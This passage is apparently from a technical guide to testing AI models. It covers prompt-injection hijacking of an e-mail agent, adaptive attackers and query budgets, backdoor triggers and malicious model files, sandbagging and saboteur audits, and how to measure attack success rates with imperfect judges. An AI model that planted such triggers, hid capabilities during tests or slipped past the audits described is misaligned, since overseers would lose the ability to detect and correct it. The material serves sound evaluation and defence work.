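Models can also notice that they are being tested, a problem Petri's developers have kept working on. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this in January, along with 70 new scenarios. Version 3.0 followed in the spring, with an add-on called Dish. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes audits of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI inside a sandbox, with their real system prompts and tools. Another add-on, Bloom, examines one chosen behaviour in more depth.

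Anthropic has handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, so that others would see the results as neutral. Mitchell (2026) reported the transfer on 8 May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now offers over 170 seeds and lists the UK AI Security Institute's red team as a partner. The handover removes one conflict of interest, but the tester still chooses the auditor and the judge. If both come from the same developer as the target, they may share the target's blind spots.

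### How much adaptive search adds

The clearest numbers come from NIST's January 2025 work on agent hijacking. It used AgentDojo, a public collection of office-style tasks with planted instructions, to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. NIST and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for that agent, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time. A team that had run only the public attacks would have thought the agent fairly robust. People developed the new attacks, so the result does not show that a program would have found the strongest one.

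For a small test of an automated attacker, an NVISO author built a chatbot with tools for checking the weather, fetching company documents and sending e-mail. Ordinary users were supposed to have only the weather tool, but the program relied on the model to enforce this. Promptfoo's basic tests broke the restriction about 13% of the time, counted after the author corrected the grader's mistakes. The iterative strategy raised this to about 27%.

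The percentages fit just 15 test cases, so the apparent doubling is a rise from two failures in the basic run to four in the iterative one. If the iterative strategy made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a third of the time. The grader had also missed one of the two failures in the basic run. The test is a helpful demonstration of the method but very weak evidence of how well it works.

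The number of tries complicates any such comparison. Suppose a fixed test sends one message with a 3% chance of success, while an adaptive attacker gets 16 tries. Even if the attacker learned nothing and every try had the same 3% chance, it would succeed at least once in 39% of cases (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39) and so appear thirteen times as good. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of queries and the same judge, then tests the attacks on tasks that neither method has used before.

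Fixed libraries are still useful because when every version of a product gets the same inputs, a change in the failure rate probably comes from the product. An adaptive attacker sends different inputs each time, so a lower score may only mean that it found weaker attacks in that run. It makes sense to search with an adaptive attacker, save the attacks that work, and add them to the fixed set for the next release. Attacks that work on the more robust models should get priority, because such attacks transferred best in NIST's hijacking competition.

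### Why a library goes stale

A set of test prompts starts to become less useful once it is published. Developers may train on the prompts, deliberately or because they collected them from the web, and deployers may add filters for the exact wording. Derczynski and colleagues call this "dataset rot". Scores keep improving while the share of the set that represents current attacks shrinks. The researchers had this problem themselves, because the conversations they used to train their GPT-2 attacker were already commonly used to train models to be safer.

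Suppose a published library of 1,000 prompts produces 100 failures this year (10%) and, after the developer has trained on it, five next year (0.5%). If 200 new, unpublished prompts for the same behaviours still produce 16 failures (8%), most of the improvement is limited to the published wording. Keeping a private set of prompts is the simplest way to check for this, provided that nobody sends it to a service that may use the inputs for training.

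CSET notes that a static tool needs an active developer to add new attacks, and that many of the tools it looked at lack one. A scanner's tests can be much older than its latest software release, so it helps to check when they last changed before relying on it.

### Tools and untrusted content

A scan through the chat window would miss the e-mail assistant's fault, as the 500 typed requests did. The test input has to go where an outsider could put it, such as a message, an attachment, a web page or the result of a tool call. The forwarding tool must also be available. Without it, the model might write "I have forwarded the invoices" when nothing has happened, or stay silent when the real product would have sent them.

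NVISO's chatbot shows why the log should include tool calls. In one test, the grader recorded a failure because the reply claimed to contain a confidential file. A model can invent a file's contents, so only the tool log can establish whether it fetched anything. The remedy depends on which happened, because an invented file is an accuracy problem, while an unauthorised fetch calls for a permission check in the program, which prompts cannot override.

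Commercial tools have begun to add such tests. Microsoft (2025) extended the red-teaming agent in its Foundry platform to cover prohibited actions, leaks of sensitive data, failure to stick to the task, and prompt injection. With any tool, some trials should include ordinary work, because an assistant that ignores every incoming e-mail would pass all the hijacking tests without being a useful product.

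### A plan with 5,000 queries

Suppose the deployer of the e-mail assistant tests 20 behaviours with 50 inputs each and runs each input five times. That takes 20 × 50 × 5 = 5,000 queries. Garak's default is ten replies per prompt, which would take 10,000 queries, so the team has to change that setting to five.

The list of behaviours should come from the threat model and include forwarding invoices to a stranger, deleting mail and sending customers false bank details. Each of the twenty behaviours gets 250 queries. If five could do serious damage and the rest would only be embarrassing, the team might do better to give those five 1,000 queries each and leave the others for later.

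The team then has to choose between more inputs and more repeats. Assume that 2% of the inputs a tester might write can trigger a certain fault, and that each of those works 30% of the time. The 250 queries then have these chances of finding the fault at least once:

| Inputs × repeats | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| 250 × 1 | 78% |
| 50 × 5 | 57% |
| 10 × 25 | 18% |

Varied inputs are better than repeated ones for discovering vulnerabilities. But 250 inputs for each of 20 behaviours means writing 5,000, and many would probably reword the same idea, which removes much of the advantage. Fifty inputs that really differ, each run five times, are more realistic. The repeats also help to distinguish an input that works most of the time from a fluke. Five failures don't prove that an input is ineffective, since one that works 3% of the time will usually fail all five times. Any input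 that succeeds even once is worth running more times.

The fifty inputs might consist of thirty known attacks, ten new attacks that the team keeps private, and ten ordinary messages such as newsletters. The whole plan would then include 3,000 queries with known attacks, 1,000 with new attacks and 1,000 with ordinary messages, and the team should report the results for each group separately. A failure recorded on an ordinary message means either that the assistant can go wrong without an attacker or that the judge raised a false alarm.

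An adaptive attacker needs its own query budget. At 16 queries per search, 5,000 queries allow about 310 searches, or 15 per behaviour. A deployer with no earlier results could reasonably use its first 5,000 queries this way, then put the successful inputs into a repeatable scan.

A query to an agent also takes more time and tokens than it might seem. At 30 seconds per trial, the scan takes almost 42 hours if trials run one at a time, or about two hours if they run on 20 copies of the product, each with a separate mailbox. At 10,000 tokens per trial and an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the target costs $150 to run, and the judge costs extra. The team should record the model version and shuffle the order of the behaviours. Otherwise, an update halfway through could make the last ten behaviours look safer than the first ten.

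People's time may cost more than the queries. Reading all 5,000 transcripts at two minutes each would take 167 hours. If the judge flags 120 of the 4,000 attack trials, one person can read those and a random 200 of the passes in about 11 hours. The overall failure rate would be 3%, but the team needs the rate for each behaviour, because the 120 failures could be spread evenly, six per behaviour, or all come from forwarding invoices, in which case that attack works 60% of the time.

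## Inspecting weights and training data for hidden faults

Suppose the deployer of the e-mail assistant wants to replace the hosted model with a cheaper one that a stranger has adapted and uploaded to Hugging Face. The stranger has trained it to forward the latest invoices whenever an e-mail contains the words "harbour lantern". A scan of 5,000 queries would almost certainly miss this, because no tester would think of that phrase and the model behaves normally without it. But the deployer now has the weights, so it can examine the file before running it, compare the weights with the original model's, record the activations while the model reads an e-mail, and train the model further to see what changes.

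Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model file so that it runs when the model is loaded, or train a hidden behaviour into the weights. Detecting each kind requires different tools, and a clean result for one is no evidence about the other.

### Malicious code in model files

The most popular format for sharing trained models is pickle, Python's own way of storing objects. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) explains that a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can make Python import a library and call one of its functions. An attacker can use such instructions to run a command on the computer that loads the file.

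A static scanner lists a file's imports without running the file and compares them with a list of permitted or forbidden imports. The usual warning sign is a function that can execute other code. A dynamic scanner loads the file on an isolated machine and watches for suspicious system calls, such as a request to start another program. Dynamic scanning takes more computing and reveals only what the file does during that run.

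Pradhan and colleagues cite two large searches of Hugging Face. One found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 (1 in 8,400), and the other found 14 among 12,793 (1 in 900). Neither count includes malicious files that the scanner missed, so the true share is unknown. Malicious files still seem rare, which makes false alarms a serious problem. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files would have raised about 7,600 false alarms in the larger search.

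*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found both false alarms and missed threats on Hugging Face, which displays the most severe verdict from any of its scanners. Harmless models with a "Lambda layer", which is custom code in the Keras format, received the label "Unsafe". Two malicious files in the skops format received the label "Safe", although none of the scanners could read that format. Before relying on a label, a deployer should check which scanners examined the file.

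Lists of forbidden imports are never complete, and Pradhan and colleagues built new attacks that got past current scanners. It's safer to choose weights in a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, and to load anything else on an isolated machine. But changing the format wouldn't remove the "harbour lantern" behaviour, because it is in the numbers.

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that a rare trigger activates. The most direct way to look for one is to search the training data. Suppose the deployer had bought 20,000 training examples from a supplier and 1% were poisoned. Then 200 examples would pair "harbour lantern" with a forwarding command, and a program that looks for phrases that nearly always precede the same action could find them. The program would also flag innocent phrases, such as a standard invoice footer,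 so someone has to read the matches. It would miss a trigger that is a topic or a writing style.

People who download a finished model rarely get its training data, and an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples. Microsoft's scanner tries to recover them from the model itself:

1. Prompt the model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation, and collect what it writes. Backdoored models tend to reproduce parts of the poisoned data, including the trigger.
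2. Pick out the suspicious phrases.
3. Score how each phrase affects the model. A trigger draws the model's attention (the mechanism that weighs different parts of the input) almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much less random. Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't need the exact wording.
4. Return a ranked list of possible triggers.

The tester can then add the top candidate phrases to ordinary e-mails. If the assistant forwards invoices in 96 of 100 trials with "harbour lantern" and in none without it, the phrase almost certainly triggers the forwarding.

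*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) poisoned with backdoors that release a fixed reply, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The clean sample is so small that a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 21% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. A deployer that screened 50 clean models might therefore get anywhere from no false alarms to about ten. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner was less reliable when the trigger released varied output, such as insecure code. Microsoft itself recommends the scanner only as one component of a defence.

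The scanner also depends on the model leaking its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 short outputs from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter, and only one was related to that trigger. The experiment covered one model and did not run the whole scanner. The trigger was also a style of writing, which gives the model no fixed phrase to memorise, but attackers can choose such triggers.

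In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test what a defender can find if they know which behaviour to worry about and have the weights, but have no training data or clean version for comparison. One method inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, as well as the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked.

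But the researchers had put the trigger in the pool and tested it in the right position. With a vocabulary of 120,000 tokens, a random pool of 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger only a fifth of the time, and would never include a phrase like "harbour lantern". The search also takes 3.6 million queries per model, which is impractical on a paid service.

Three other methods used gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. None recovered a planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, which are false alarms in a search for sabotage but still vulnerabilities that the tester should report. Hughes and colleagues suggest that unusual susceptibility to jailbreaks may itself be a sign of tampering.

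Some detectors examine the weights without running any input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that analyzes how additional training changed a model and flags any model with a higher anomaly score than a set of clean ones. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training). After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. They had measured the earlier false-alarm rate on models trained with a single recipe, and a deployer may not know what recipe a stranger used.

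IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, studied the problem for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weight analysis is fast but becomes much less effective on large, complex models. Working backwards to the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, but it needs far more computing power. The report considers large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

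### Goals and knowledge in the activations

Some faults have no trigger phrase. A model may conceal what it can do, for example, or quietly favour one country's interests. Testers can look for signs of this in the activations, and the simplest tool is a linear probe. The tester collects examples of two kinds, such as honest and dishonest answers, and averages the activations for each kind at one layer of the model. The score for a new input is then

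score = a · (m₁ − m₀)

where *a* is the new activation vector, m₁ is the average for dishonest answers and m₀ the average for honest ones. A high score means that the new activations resemble those for dishonest answers. The tester sets the alarm threshold using ordinary text.

Reese and colleagues tested probes on models with planted triggers. They measured how often a probe scored a randomly chosen input that activated the backdoor above one that did not, where guessing would give 50%. The average was 93.5% at the best layer. It was 99.8% when training placed the planted reply immediately after the trigger, but 86.5% when the reply could come anywhere later. The researchers trained these probes on examples with the trigger, so the result shows that a probe can recognise a known backdoor when it is activated. Other probes have worked without such examples, but they too can respond only once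 a trigger appears, so they are more useful for monitoring a model than for searching for hidden backdoors.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates a model's activations into many features, which people or other models then try to interpret. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), such features distinguished prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. A tester who finds a feature that looks like "deception" should therefore run more tests before reporting a fault.

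*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for finding hidden faults on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An AI investigator using ordinary chat identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It had a second model write varied texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. A tester with the weights can always do this, but a hosted product may accept only chat messages.

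Tools that read or altered activations helped the investigator on some models and made it worse on others. Steering the activations towards honesty reduced its success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often produced false confessions, and the investigator wasted time following them up. The investigator could make ten guesses per run, which inflates even the better scores. Every model had a planted fault, so the experiment can't show how often the investigator would report a fault in a model without one.

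### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group plants a fault and another looks for it without knowing what it is. Anthropic's hidden-objectives audit of March 2025 used a model trained to exploit flaws in how its replies were graded and to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. The audit included no specially made harmless models, so it was a poor test of false alarms. Later that year, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an automated agent had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

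*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest, run by AISI and its partners, over sandbagging, or hiding a capability during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, some with odd habits meant to cause false alarms. A blue team of the same size had the weights and 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run deception probes. In a second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

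The percentages below are the blue team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had made | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates a weaker model on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
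| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches language | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, worse than a coin toss. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The probes had pointed to one of the sandbagging models, and using them would have somewhat improved the team's predictions. But the probes also responded to double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

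Training was the most useful method. After the blue team trained Cedar on a single correct answer, Cedar's scores rose sharply, which suggested that it had been hiding the ability. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, though later analysis suggests it would probably have worked. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at proving that a model was doing it.

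Anthropic's next audit had a much better result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one person had two hours to judge three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. An automated agent had already produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. The auditor classified all five models correctly without inspecting the weights. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because they obscured the few damning transcripts among thousands. The person found the other two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, which is probably the main reason they were easier to catch than Cedar and Oak.

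### Planted and natural faults

These experiments show that some methods can find hidden faults, but not how often they would find faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in different ways. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour and had weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Since the planting method can make this much difference, the rate for accidental faults could easily fall outside that range.

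It is unclear whether planted faults are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make the fault easier to spot. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to sandbag can do so without writing out a plan, so auditors lose a clue that a naturally deceptive model might provide. Natural faults can also be less distinct. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that models learn from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grass. Attackers may be able to exploit these like planted triggers, but no one has a list of them to check search results against.

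Researchers who use planted faults can reasonably reply that these are the only cases with a known answer. If an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, the model may be clean or the method may have failed. Taylor and colleagues could enter a password and confirm that Cedar had a hidden ability. The experiments are justified because researchers need such cases to calculate detection rates, but the backdoor scanner's 88% is not a rate for natural faults.

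Researchers can make the results more informative by planting faults in many ways and including harmless models with strange habits. They could also keep old versions of models in which users later discovered a fault, and give them to auditors who have not heard about it. Those cases would test auditors on known faults that nobody planted, but would leave out faults that users never noticed.

It would be simpler for the e-mail deployer to download the original model from its developer. The scanner missed about one in eight poisoned models under favourable conditions, so a clean scan is a weak reason to trust a stranger's version. With either model, the ban on forwarding while handling outside mail would also prevent "harbour lantern" from triggering the release of invoices.

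## Measuring how often a vulnerability appears

Once a tester has found a vulnerability, the deployer will want to know how often it occurs, both to decide whether to delay the release and to check whether a later fix has worked. It is easy to go wrong here by comparing rates that count different things or by assuming that every verdict from the judge is correct.

### What an attack success rate counts

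The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that the judge counts as failures of the model. Many published figures have the same name but count something else. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that these figures usually give the share of *goals* the attacker reached. A goal is one forbidden request, and the attacker may have had many attempts at it.

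Suppose a tester makes 50 forbidden requests ten times each, and the judge flags 25 of the 500 replies. The rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per goal is 50% if the flagged replies came from 25 different requests, but 6% if they all came from three. If a report gives only "attack success rate: 50%", readers can't tell whether the rate is per attempt or per goal.

### When two rates are comparable

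According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two rates can be compared only if both estimate the same quantity and measure it accurately. In practice, anyone comparing two models or two attacks has to keep the behaviours, number of attempts, sampling settings and judge's accuracy the same.

Both tests need to use the same requests, all of which the model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 requests that an earlier study had labeled harmful and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activity, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers such requests gets a bad score even though it did nothing wrong.

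The number of attempts can affect a measured success rate more than the choice of attack does. One paper reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The new method sampled 392 replies to each request and kept the most harmful-looking one, while the rival sampled only one. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

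Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal on Vicuna, a small model. An attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies per request, and one that hides the request in a science-fiction story succeeded on 32% with one reply. With five replies each, the rates became 16% and 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

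The effect of sampling settings depends on the number of attempts. The main setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 under 49 settings and found that a single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all of them. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

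The choice of judge can change the result the most. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests. When any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time and ranked first. The same attack succeeded 2.7% of the time and ranked last when a language model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing. Many of the replies that the first method counted as successes only translated the request back into English.

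Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Yet the measured failure rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on their replies. The 60% could result, for example, if the judge caught 90% of that system's failures but also flagged 30% of its good replies.

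### From 12 flags to an estimate

Suppose the e-mail tester wants to know how often the assistant's summary presents a stranger's false bank details as genuine. She can't tell this from the tool log, so she uses a language model to judge the summaries. She sends 400 different e-mails once each, and the judge flags 12 summaries, or 3%.

She first has to allow for chance, since another 400 e-mails would probably not produce exactly 12 flags. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% range of about 1.7% to 5.2% for the rate at which the judge raises flags. This range does not allow for the judge's mistakes.

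To correct for those, the tester needs a set of replies that people have already labelled. Suppose the judge catches 45 of 50 known failures (90%) and clears 196 of 200 known good replies (98%). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests such as disease screening. Lee and colleagues write it for correct answers, but it works equally well for failures:

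p = (q + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

- *p* is the true failure rate.
- *q* is the share of replies that the judge flags.
- *r* is the share of true failures that the judge catches.
- *s* is the share of good replies that the judge clears.

The formula follows from the two sources of flags. True failures contribute r × p and false alarms contribute (1 − s) × (1 − p). Setting their sum equal to q and solving for p gives the correction. Here,

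p = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88 ≈ 1.1%

This means about 4.5 of the 400 summaries were real failures, and the judge caught about four of them. The other eight flags were false alarms. When failures are rare, even a judge that correctly passes 98% of good replies can produce mostly false alarms.

The data do not show that the fault exists. A fault-free assistant would still get flags on 2% of its summaries, and the range for the flag rate extends down to 1.7%. Correcting both ends of that range gives a true fault rate between zero and 3.6%. A fault-free assistant would get 12 or more flags about 11% of the time.

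Even this range is too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 90% and 98%, which were estimated from only 250 labelled replies. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend includes that uncertainty and runs from zero to about 4.3%. In this example, more than half of the uncertainty comes from the 200 good replies, so labelling more of those would narrow the interval more than labelling more failures.

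Reading the 12 flagged summaries would help the tester most and takes only a few minutes. If four are real failures, she has proved that the fault exists, and her estimate of its rate becomes roughly 0.4% to 2.8%, assuming the judge catches 90% of failures. Reading the 388 cleared summaries would tell her much less, because they would contain only about 0.5 missed failures on average.

She could then report: "We sent 400 different e-mails once each to version 2.3 at its default temperature. The judge flagged 12 summaries (3.0%), and a person confirmed four of them. Allowing for failures the judge misses, we estimate a rate of 1.1%, with a 95% range of about 0.4% to 2.8%."

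### How accurate judges are

The judge in this example may be better than many real ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on replies from four models under several kinds of attack. It reports that widely used judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. One judge was right on 45% of one model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's.

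These percentages apply only to replies that another automated judge had already flagged, because the people labelled only those. This left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The result is still worrying, because flagged replies determine an attack success rate. In one comparison, correcting for false alarms moved an attack that tries many variations and keeps the best from the highest success rate to the lowest.

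Adding judges did not solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Even a tester with three judges should therefore have people label some replies.

The correction formula also magnifies errors in the flag rate when its denominator, r + s − 1, is small. The denominator is 0.88 in the e-mail example, but it would be 0.1 for a judge that catches 60% of failures and clears 50% of good replies. A one-point error in the flag rate would then move the estimate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting the denominator and treating estimates with more caution when it is small.

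Fiedler also warns against measuring a judge's accuracy on one model and reusing the result for another. On biology exam questions, one judge's denominator was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In the study's worst case, applying the same correction to both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence. These were exam answers, but the same error could easily occur in a safety test.

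Suppose an update to the e-mail assistant removes the fault but makes its summaries wordier, so the judge now passes only 96% of good summaries and flags about 4%. If the tester still uses the old pass rate of 98%, she will estimate a failure rate of 2.3%, about twice the old estimate, and might reject an update that worked.

### Repeated attempts

An attack with a low success rate can still be likely to succeed at least once over many tries, as in the earlier 3% example. For a success rate p of 1.14% (the unrounded estimate), the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, or about 68%.

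Repeated tries also increase the uncertainty. Before anyone reads the flagged summaries, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.6%, even if the judge's error rates are known exactly. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries could therefore be anywhere from zero to 97%. Quoting only the 68% would make the measurement look more precise than it is.

The formula also depends on whether the attacker varies the wording or repeats it. Suppose 5% of possible wordings work 23% of the time and the rest never work, which gives the same average success rate of about 1.1%. An attacker who sends 100 different wordings still has about a 68% chance of success. One who picks a single wording at random and sends it 100 times has only about a 5% chance.

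The effects of other departures from independence are harder to calculate. An attacker who learns from each reply can succeed more often than the formula predicts. A deployer who blocks a sender after ten suspicious messages can make later tries worthless. Tries can also affect each other, as in the AISI tests where agents found accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

Simply repeating a request can be effective. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, although the two studies did not use identical judges. A paper that reports a new attack's success over 50 tries should therefore compare it with 50 repetitions of the plain request.

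Repetition also gives the judge more chances to produce a false positive. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of their 50 plain requests 100 times. With a single try per request, the success rate was zero under all three of their judges. With 100 tries, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% using a search for refusal phrases, 80% using a trained classifier and 50% using a language model judge. An informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%.

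If 1,000 independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because a fault with that rate would produce no failures in 1,000 trials 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this upper limit. If the judge catches only 90% of failures, the limit rises to about 0.33%. As in the scan plan, repeated trials of the same e-mail provide less evidence than trials of different e-mails.

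### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

By the same shortcut, a developer would need three million trials without a failure to support a claim that fewer than one in a million trials fail. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a billion users could produce many failures even at a rate of one in a billion. Nobody can test for such low rates just by running more trials, so researchers have tried to estimate them from smaller tests.

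Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small test can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The single answers were generated by always picking the most likely token, so the sampling method differed as well as the number of answers. The judge also has to be extremely accurate, because a random false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 answers would be enough to flag about 63% of the requests.

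Their method for estimating such rates with less work is importance sampling, which draws answers from a version of the model that fails more often and then corrects for the change:

1. Alter the model's activations so that harmful answers become more likely.
2. Draw answers from the altered model and have the judge mark the harmful ones.
3. Weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one.
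4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of answers.

Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 500 answers from the original would probably contain no failures. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the method requires access to the model's internals. They also found that harmless changes of wording could change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

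The altered model can be difficult to build. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead samples only from the original model and spends more of the budget on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. This method avoids extra training but uses the model's internal values, so a deployer with ordinary access to a hosted model can't use it.

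Forecasting the effect of more tries requires less access. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try each request a limited number of times and estimate how unequal the requests are. They describe the inequality with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Their forecast for N tries, based on a test with n tries, is

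success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n / N)ᵅ

where a smaller α means that success grows more slowly. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1⁰·³, or about 70%. Treating all requests as equally difficult would give more than 99%. The abstract gives an average error of 1.66 percentage points for forecasts from 100 tries to 1,000, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The forecast applies only to the combination of attack, model and judge in the test, and a different set of requests could change α.

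A deployer may also need to predict how a model will behave when customers send many more kinds of request than the testers did. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance that each test query produces the bad behaviour, then extend the trend in the ten highest chances to larger numbers of queries. In their model, the negative logarithm of the highest chance shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the highest chance is 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000, it would be about 0.56% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

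In tests on dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 86% of forecasts extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. A forecast of 2% could therefore mean a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, which is accurate enough for deciding whether to investigate but not for promising customers a failure rate. Most of the experiments measured the chance that a model would produce a particular text or keyword, which is only a rough substitute for the chance that it would give useful instructions.

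Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries, but attackers are likely to send different ones. For the e-mail assistant, a forecast based on ordinary supplier messages would be unreliable for the first month after a working attack appears on a public forum.

### Ranking vulnerabilities by severity

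A failure rate does not show which fault to fix first. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the severity of the harm separately from the model's compliance and the resources the attack requires, because a single score can hide the effect of each. A compliance scale cannot replace a severity scale. People rated replies for *A Coin Flip for Safety* from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and they could label malicious code harmful even if it would not run.

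For faults with mainly financial effects, the deployer can multiply the rate by the number of monthly opportunities and the average loss. The figures below are invented:

| Fault in the e-mail assistant | Rate | Opportunities per month | Average loss | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a due date out of a summary | 6% | 100,000 ordinary e-mails | €2 | €12,000 |
| Presents false bank details as genuine | 1.1% | 500 fraudulent e-mails | €10,000 | €55,000 |
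| Deletes a customer's mailbox | 0.01% | 100,000 ordinary e-mails | €3,000 | €30,000 |

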